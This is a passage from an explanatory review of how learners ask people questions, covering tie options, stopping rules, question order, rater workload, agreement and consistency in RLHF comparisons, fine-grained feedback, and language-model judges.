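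P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R₂ − R₁))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

When δ is zero, nobody answers "about equal" and the formula becomes the ordinary logistic one. The table shows the effect of δ = 1, the value used in the simulations.

| Difference in reward | Picks the worse option, forced choice | Picks the worse option, tie allowed | Says "about equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
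| 0 | Neither is worse | Neither is worse | 46% |
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 38% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The tie option reduces the number of correct answers as well as wrong ones. When the options differ by 1, the share of people who pick the better one falls from 73 to 50 per cent. But a tie is also informative. If one candidate reward implies the options are equal and another implies a difference of 3, the answer "about equal" favours the first candidate by more than four to one.

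Bıyık and colleagues ran their simulations twice, once using the "about equal" answers and once discarding them. Using them helped on three of the four tasks and made little difference on the fourth. The learner also learned faster from simulated users who could call a tie than from those who had to choose, even when the threshold for a tie varied between users and the learner did not know it.

The real participants in that study had to choose one option every time. The contractors who trained the 2017 system could call a tie or press "can't tell", but Christiano and colleagues didn't run a comparison without those keys. So none of these studies measured how much a tie option helps when people use it. A tired person might say "about equal" because it takes no thought, while a simulated user says it only when the formula calls for it.

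Skipping a question loses more information than marking a tie. If people mostly skip close pairs and the system discards the skips, the reward model learns mostly from clear cases and gets little evidence about which options are equally good. Recording every skip as a tie would also be wrong, because someone who can't follow a clip hasn't judged the two options equal. The 2017 system avoided both problems by giving people separate keys for ties and skips, although it relied on them to use the keys as intended.

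### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also gave each question a penalty, which could reflect how long it takes to answer, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the options are to interpret. The learner asks the question with the highest information gain minus penalty, and stops when every question scores below zero. Like the volume removed, information gain shrinks as answers accumulate, so if no single question provides enough information to outweigh its penalty, a longer series wouldn't on average either.

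They tested this with a cost function that is lower for pairs differing mainly in one feature, such as two drives at different speeds but in the same position on the road. They tuned the function on 100 simulated users and tried the stopping rule on 100 others. The rule stopped the questions close to the best possible point on every task.

The formula subtracts a penalty from a number of bits, and the penalty is hard to set because someone has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's patience is worth. Tests with simulated users don't help, because simulated users don't lose patience. People may also dislike it when the learner stops asking questions early, since one of the first people to teach Simon became sceptical when it ran out of questions.

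### The order of the questions

A learner that always asks about whatever it is least sure of can jump between unrelated subjects. When it asks for demonstrations, each question may also require the person to start from a different point in the task. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki argue in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* that these changes can make teachers slower or more prone to mistakes, which reduces the quality of their teaching.

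*Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning*, Racca's doctoral thesis (2020), describes a strategy that aims to minimise the teacher's workload by considering the flow of the questions. The researchers compared it with uncertainty sampling and a hybrid of the two, first in simulation and then with 26 people who answered questions from a NAO, a small humanoid robot. The choice of strategy affected teachers' error rates, response times and workload. The researchers recommend the hybrid as a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work the teachers felt they were doing. A learner therefore seems to lose some efficiency when it makes its sequence of questions comfortable, but it can provide some of that comfort and still keep some of the efficiency.

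If a comfortable sequence means several related questions in a row, it conflicts with the advice of Thomas and colleagues, who wanted consecutive documents to differ clearly so that one rating would not influence the next. The right order probably depends on the kind of answer, since the previous question may sway someone rating a web page from "bad" to "perfect" but is unlikely to sway someone stating a fact about a kitchen.

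### What the learner shows with a question

In 2010, Rosenthal and Dey looked at the information earlier systems gave people when requesting a label. They found five common features: how uncertain the system was, how much context it gave, how detailed that context was, the label it predicted, and a request for feedback. They then tested how these affected accuracy. In one study, people labelled recordings of their own physical activity. In the other, they sorted strangers' emails into folders and judged how interruptible strangers were at work.

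Amershi and colleagues report that, in both studies, people were most accurate when they saw enough context and the system's prediction, but not its uncertainty. Surprisingly, withholding the uncertainty helped, possibly because people who know the system is unsure start to doubt its correct predictions.

Showing people the system's prediction is risky because they may copy it. Suppose that a person is right 70 per cent of the time on their own, and copies the prediction on 30 per cent of questions. If the predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, the person's accuracy rises to 76 per cent. If they are right only half the time, it falls to 64 per cent. Uncertainty sampling tends to select questions on which the predictions are often wrong, which may be why suggestions on uncertain clauses hindered Baldridge and Palmer's novice. When a person copies a prediction, the learner also gets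 its own guess back and treats it as new evidence.

A later experiment seems to favour admitting uncertainty. *Ask The Right Question* (2012), a blog post, describes work by Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey in which robots asked for help from people who were busy with timed tasks and free to ignore them. One robot led participants through a building and could ask them where a room was. People reportedly took more care over their answers if the robot expressed uncertainty. But they also reportedly didn't seem to notice when the robots were uncertain, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Even if both claims are right, a robot that expresses uncertainty could make people more careful without making their labels more accurate.

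Learners can also tell people what their answers are for. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Rashid and colleagues of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Users who were told how much their ratings would help the whole community rated more films than those who were told nothing, and users who were told how much they would help people with similar tastes rated more still. This is one of the few measured ways to get more answers from volunteers, although a larger number of ratings does not show whether they are accurate.

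### Questions asked during another task

Simon's invited and conditional queries changed the points in a lesson at which the robot asked questions. A robot can also ask questions while helping someone with another task. Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues tested this in *Opportunistic Active Learning for Grounding Natural Language Descriptions* (2017), with 30 students and staff at their university. Each person described one of four objects on a table, and the robot had to guess which one they meant. Before guessing, it could ask whether a word applied to other objects nearby.

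One version of the robot stayed on topic. If someone described "a blue cylinder", it could ask only about "blue" and "cylinder", and it asked at most three questions. The other version, which the researchers called inquisitive, could ask up to five questions about any word it had ever heard, such as "heavy". Each of the three rounds had new participants and new objects. Between rounds, each version learned from its own conversations. In the last round, both versions could ask only three questions, all on topic, so that they differed only in what they had learned.

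The inquisitive robot guessed correctly more often than the on-topic robot in every round. The on-topic robot did slightly worse than the one in four expected by chance. But each version played only ten games per round, so a single game changed its score by up to ten percentage points. The inquisitive robot had also asked more questions in the first two rounds, so some of its advantage may come from getting more answers rather than from getting off-topic ones.

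A robot that asks opportunistic questions can ask only about objects within reach, which may not be the ones it would learn most from. How much it gains from the answers depends on whether people use the same words again. In the last round, 46 of the 70 words people used had come up in an earlier round. In a setting where people kept using new words, most of the extra answers would not have helped.

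People who met the inquisitive robot in the second round were slightly more likely to feel that it asked too many questions. People in the first round were not, even though it asked roughly two more questions than the other version. It had no off-topic words to ask about in that round, so the relevance of the questions may have bothered people more than the number. Across the rounds, people also found the inquisitive robot more fun and were more willing to have one fetch things for them, but its better guesses may explain this as well as its questions do.

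The people who answered off-topic questions in the second round did not benefit from their answers, since the robot used them only in the third. Unlike MovieLens, Thomason and colleagues did not tell participants whom their answers would help. They suggest that a robot could learn when to accept less success on the current task in order to do better on later ones, instead of following a fixed limit on questions.

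### A choice of examples and a way to undo

CueFlik, a program that learns to recognise a kind of image, lets people choose from examples it suggests. Amershi and colleagues summarise three studies of it. In the first, people who saw only the best and worst matches for their concept trained significantly better models than people who saw every image in ranked order. In the second, people trained even better models when the program showed them a summary of what the model had learned and a set of useful images to choose from.

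This arrangement addresses two complaints. People keep some control over the lesson, which Simon's teachers missed when it asked constantly, and they can skip an ambiguous image without refusing a question. But the learner loses control over which examples it gets. If people choose the examples they find easiest, the labels may be lopsided, as they were when one DUALIST user labelled mostly words about university courses.

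In the third study, people could undo their actions, remove labels and go back to earlier versions of the model. They used these features and built better models in the same amount of time, even though they performed more actions. One participant compared working without them to "typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". Undoing is especially useful with a learner that discards every hypothesis an answer contradicts, as in the fruit example, but it only helps with mistakes that people notice.

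### Predicting where people will be wrong

All of these remedies would work better if the learner knew which questions a particular person tends to get wrong. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, by Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, describes Theodon, a statistical model that Meta uses for this purpose. It estimates how the frequency of each label and the accuracy of the labellers vary with a classifier's score. The estimated accuracy can therefore be high where the classifier is confident and lower where it is not, or follow some other pattern in the data. The researchers tested Theodon on public datasets and on data from Meta's integrity work, which deals with harmful content.

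Nguyen and colleagues use the estimates to infer the true label from the answers people have already given. A learner could also use them to choose questions. Suppose a model like Theodon estimated that people err 15 per cent of the time on an example the classifier gives a probability of 0.5, and 5 per cent on one it gives 0.8. By the earlier formula, an answer would provide 0.39 bits of information on the first example and 0.49 on the second, so the learner should ask about the second.

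Estimates like these become less reliable if people change. A learner that also allowed for mood and fatigue, as *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* proposes, would need a way to observe them. Asking people how tired they are would add another question. Response times are easier to collect, but people may speed up because they are tired or because they have had practice. A learner that treats a quick answer as a sign of an easy question could therefore send more work to someone who has stopped reading carefully.

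## Do the findings about users hold for paid raters comparing model outputs?

The complaints about constant questions came from end users with their own goals. Much of the evidence on unreliable answers came from paid workers, so it applies more directly to paid raters who compare model outputs. Users of chat services fall between these groups, because the services sometimes interrupt their work to show them two replies and ask which is better, which is a rater's job.

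### Workload among paid raters

Paid raters usually aren't teaching the model anything of their own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, an early language model that learned from human comparisons. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote instructions for the raters, settled edge cases with them in a shared chat room, and chose them partly by how well their rankings matched the researchers' own.

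A rater in this position is unlikely to feel, as some of Simon's teachers did, that the learner has taken over the lesson. Raters also see only a series of replies, not what the model has learned, so unlike Simon's teachers they can't tell which comparisons are informative.

Pay also changes what people do when they dislike a question. A volunteer can ignore it, but a rater with a quota has a reason to pick any answer and move on. This may be worse for the learner than a skipped question, because Angluin and colleagues showed that wrong answers can be much harder to learn from than "I don't know". If annoyed raters guess instead of refusing, a study that counts complaints or skipped questions will miss the effect.

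Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, measured how demanding raters find their work, though with only three annotators and 21 requests to describe an image. The annotators ranked four replies, edited a reply by hand, or corrected it step by step with the researchers' own tool. With that tool, the annotator replaces the first wrong word, often by clicking on one of the model's other candidates, and the model rewrites everything after it. The annotators then filled in a standard workload questionnaire.

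| | Ranking four replies | Editing by hand | Step-by-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per request | 336 seconds | 681 seconds | 330 seconds |
| Average time per request | 684 seconds | 711 seconds | 516 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 10, 10 = heaviest) | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Requests that ended with an acceptable reply | 11 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

One annotator found ranking "mentally taxing" because they had to keep a very long context in mind, and liked seeing immediate progress with the correction tool. The ranking score is near the middle of the scale, so ranking seems moderately demanding. The questionnaire doesn't show whether the annotators resented being asked. Comparing two replies is probably easier than ranking four.

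Comparisons of text can take far longer than the three to five seconds that Christiano's contractors needed for a pair of clips. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people took 419 seconds on average, about seven minutes, to choose between two long replies to a difficult question about a document. At that rate, the one or two dozen questions that Cakmak thought a robot could ask before becoming a burden would take between one and three hours.

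### Chat users who get two replies

How often users give feedback depends on why they are there. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for software developers over nine weeks. They clicked thumbs up or down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. In contrast, unpaid visitors to the French government's site compar:IA had typed about 600,000 prompts and cast more than 250,000 votes on pairs of anonymous replies by February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). Since one conversation can contain several prompts, probably more than two in five conversations ended in a vote. But the site's purpose is to compare models, and teachers also use it in class.

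Neither figure shows how often people respond when an ordinary chat service interrupts them with two replies. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, when people could regenerate a reply and then say whether the new one was better. Of these, 63 per cent said they had done so at least once. But the researchers had looked for people who gave feedback, and ChatGPT did not yet show two replies side by side.

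Some users dislike the newer request. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, one user says the narrow columns are hard to read on a tablet, so when short of time they skip both replies or pick one at random. The same user was shocked to get a comparison during a conversation about a parent's illness. Another user, in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, deletes the chat whenever the request appears and objects to doing unpaid testing. In *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*, a programmer complains that any click on a reply counts as a vote, so they can't copy the code and try it first.

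These posts come from people annoyed enough to write, so they don't show how common the feeling is. Like some of Simon's teachers, they object to being interrupted. A small survey in *GameArena* (2024) gives a rough idea of how people feel about voting when they have agreed to do it. Its 100 recruited participants tried Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on pairs of replies. Only 45 per cent enjoyed it and fewer than 40 per cent were satisfied. The researchers were promoting a rival platform built around games, which scored much better.

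Many voters read the answers they vote on. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a site where people ask a question and vote on two anonymous answers. Visitors passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic. However, the researchers counted only 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes, or 77 per cent. They rejected votes cast too quickly for the person to have read both answers, and all votes from browsers where this happened often. They also removed votes they considered noisy, so the rejected votes were not necessarily all careless.

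The site let people vote for a tie or say that both answers were bad, and 22 per cent of the counted votes were one or the other. ChatGPT users who complained in *Stupid Feature* about having to choose between two wrong or identical replies wanted a similar option. When they have to choose, their answer looks like a preference for one reply even if they have none.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that a vote from someone who doesn't care often looks the same as a vote on two replies that are hard to tell apart. It suggests checking whether a user's votes together imply a sensible ranking of models, or asking for a written reason. McDonnell and colleagues found that relevance judgments improved when workers had to copy a supporting passage. But ChatGPT users who find one click intrusive would probably not welcome being asked for a written reason too.

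### Agreement between raters

Raters comparing text agree with one another only somewhat more often than chance. According to Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, researchers and annotators agreed 63 per cent of the time on the comparisons Anthropic collected to train its assistant. *Ideation Arena* (2026) reports agreement among experts comparing research ideas written by language models, and *MindTailor* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues' 2023 figures for people judging chatbots.

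| What people compared | Whose answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies (Anthropic) | Researchers and annotators | 63% |
| Assistant replies from the same data | Wu's 50 participants and the stored labels | 56% |
| Research ideas | Experts on a panel of 105 | 57% |
| Chatbot replies, counting ties | Pairs of people | About 63% |
| Chatbot replies, leaving out ties | Pairs of people | About 81% |

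With two options, people who guess at random agree half the time. The last two rows show how much the treatment of ties matters. In much of the disagreement about chatbots, one person saw a tie and the other preferred one of the replies. The figures also depend on who the raters were. A project that hires people because they agree with its researchers, as OpenAI did, should get higher agreement for that reason alone.

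None of these rates measures how consistent any single rater is. Suppose two people agree on 63 per cent of comparisons. They might share the same view of what is better but each make a random mistake 25 per cent of the time, since 0.75² + 0.25² is about 0.63. Each would then give the same answer to a repeated question only 63 per cent of the time. Or they might have different tastes on 37 per cent of the pairs, and each repeat their own answer every time.

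A majority vote would correct random mistakes but hide differences in taste. Showing one person the same pair twice can separate the two.

### The same pair twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether paid raters repeat their choices. Participants earned 14 dollars an hour to compare pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, only one reply drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. They repeated 74 per cent of the choices they had called "much better" and 59 per cent of those they had called "slightly better", but a gap that wide would arise by chance about a sixth of the time in samples this small.

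If every changed answer were a switch from one output to the other, caused by independent mistakes, a rater who repeats 68 per cent of their choices would be wrong 20 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives error rates of 15 per cent for strong preferences and 29 per cent for slight ones. These rates are probably too high, because switching to "about the same" also counted as a changed answer.

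If a reward model is also least sure about the pairs on which people have only a slight preference, uncertainty sampling would pick the less informative questions. By the earlier formula for information, an answer about a pair the model puts at 50–50 would then carry 0.13 bits, and one about a pair at 80–20 would carry 0.26. The researchers in this study considered slight preferences so unreliable that they left them out of their later tests, which used 291 of the 673 choices in which people had preferred one reply.

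People can be more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two replies on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. But it may be easier to judge whether two texts are alike than which is better, and a one-point change on a preference scale can turn a slight preference into a tie.

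Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated items in two existing collections of ratings. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a friendly greeting. The researchers think people often have no real preference about such a reply and give a number because the task requires one. They examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange very differently, and attributed 57 per cent of them to this lack of preference. They had picked those cases for their inconsistency, so the figure doesn't show how often raters lack a preference in general.

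In the other collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. Their ratings of two requests with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17 per cent of cases. The less consistent raters also rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. Random mistakes around a shared view would not produce that gap, so collecting more answers from the same mix of people would not remove it.

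Wu tested whether people notice when a choice they have made is switched. Fifty participants compared pairs of replies and then explained each choice. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9 per cent of these switches, and many explained why the rejected reply was better. This suggests that few people form a strong attachment to either reply, though it doesn't show that they would have chosen differently a second time, since they couldn't see the two replies side by side.

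Wu also trained reward models after reversing some labels in Anthropic's data. Reversing the 30 per cent of labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 per cent on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. But Uy found that mistakes near the boundary did no extra harm. The results may differ because Wu's test was more severe. It reversed every label on the closest pairs, whereas a rater who guesses still gets half of them right.

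### Marks, corrections and reasons

Chat users often say things that a vote could not convey, but estimates of how often vary widely. *WildFeedback* (2024) found comments on earlier replies, such as thanks or requests for revision, in 12.8 per cent of 148,715 longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 48.5 per cent of the first 1,000 such conversations in the same collection. Both relied on automatic detection, so the difference probably comes from what each counted as feedback.

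In *WildFeedback*, more than twice as many conversations contained dissatisfaction as satisfaction. By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the thumbs ratings that users gave Anthropic's assistant Claude in October and November 2024 were positive. The two samples come from different services and periods, but a developer who looked only at thumbs ratings could easily underestimate how often people want something changed.

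CH-Wang and colleagues tested whether paid annotators could provide this kind of detail without taking much longer. Four annotators highlighted the parts of each reply that they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each mark, and chose the better reply. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9 per cent longer than just choosing the better reply. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per reply. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before.

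People preferred the resulting model to one trained on plain choices. Its Elo rating, the scale used in chess, was 1634 compared with 1465, so it would win about 73 per cent of direct comparisons. The size of the advantage is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the gap ran from 4 to 247 points. The rating was still 1620 when the researchers used no more training pairs than the other methods had, so the advantage didn't depend on getting several pairs from each reply.

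This is good evidence that asking people where a reply goes wrong can teach a model more than asking which reply is better, and that it takes little extra time. However, part of the improvement came from the model's own rewriting, and the study used only 277 replies and a fairly small model. The annotators also rarely marked exactly the same passages. The researchers think each annotator marked only some of the problems they would have agreed with, but the researchers did not check this.

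In an earlier study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), people labeled irrelevant or incoherent text, wrong facts, and missing information. This took about six minutes per question, the same as simply comparing replies. Annotators agreed more often about each kind of error than about which reply was better, probably because the instructions defined the errors more precisely. Writing a good reply from scratch took about 15 minutes.

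Corrections can also help when all the available replies are bad. For 10 of the 21 requests in the study by Yang and colleagues, none of the four replies to be ranked was acceptable. Annotators who corrected a reply always ended up with an acceptable one. GPT-5.5 chose those corrected replies in 67 per cent of its comparisons with the results of the other two methods. The researchers did not train a model on the corrected replies, so their benefit for a learner is untested.

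Wu's experiment is a reason to be careful with written explanations. People's justifications for choices they had not made were as long as their genuine ones and took as much time to write. Raters who explain a choice afterwards may invent reasons to fit whichever reply is on the screen, but if they mark faulty sentences while reading, another person can check those sentences.

### The case for and against transfer

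People are most inconsistent when two options seem almost equally good to them, and paying them doesn't change that. Developers can't easily fix this by choosing different raters, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference in how consistent they were. Like users, paid raters also seem to want to say more than which option they prefer, since annotators who were given a way to mark faults marked many. But they were following instructions, and the researchers didn't ask whether they had felt restricted when they could only choose between options.

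However, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality, where people's preferences are probably stable. Developers can also train raters, answer their questions and pay several people to judge the same pair. And the evidence that people resent questions relies heavily on cases where the questions disrupt a lesson or conversation, which is not the situation of paid raters.

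How far the older findings on reliability apply to raters depends partly on which comparisons the learner selects. If uncertainty sampling gives raters mostly comparisons that are hard to judge, the findings would apply more strongly to active learning than to ordinary rating work.

### When a language model answers

A language model doesn't get annoyed, lose concentration after four hours or have its own conversation to return to. It can also answer far more questions than people can, which weakens one reason for choosing the questions carefully.

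A language model judge can still be inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had language models judge the same items three times and measured how well each model agreed with itself. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, Llama 3.1 scored 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51. A developer can reduce this randomness by averaging several answers, but averaging won't remove a bias that affects them all.

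In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of different models chose the same reply 77 per cent of the time when each judged once. As with people, they agreed more often on specific qualities than on overall preference. This agreement may come from shared tendencies, however.

In the study of personal information, a language model that saw each user's question, both replies and the personal details used in one of them predicted the user's strong preferences only 59.6 per cent of the time. Like the study's other automatic judges, it chose the personalised reply much more often than users did. A simple reward model trained on only a few hundred comparisons by other participants reached 72.8 per cent. Participants who returned after three days repeated 74 per cent of their own strong preferences, so the reward model predicted people's choices about as well as their own earlier choices did.
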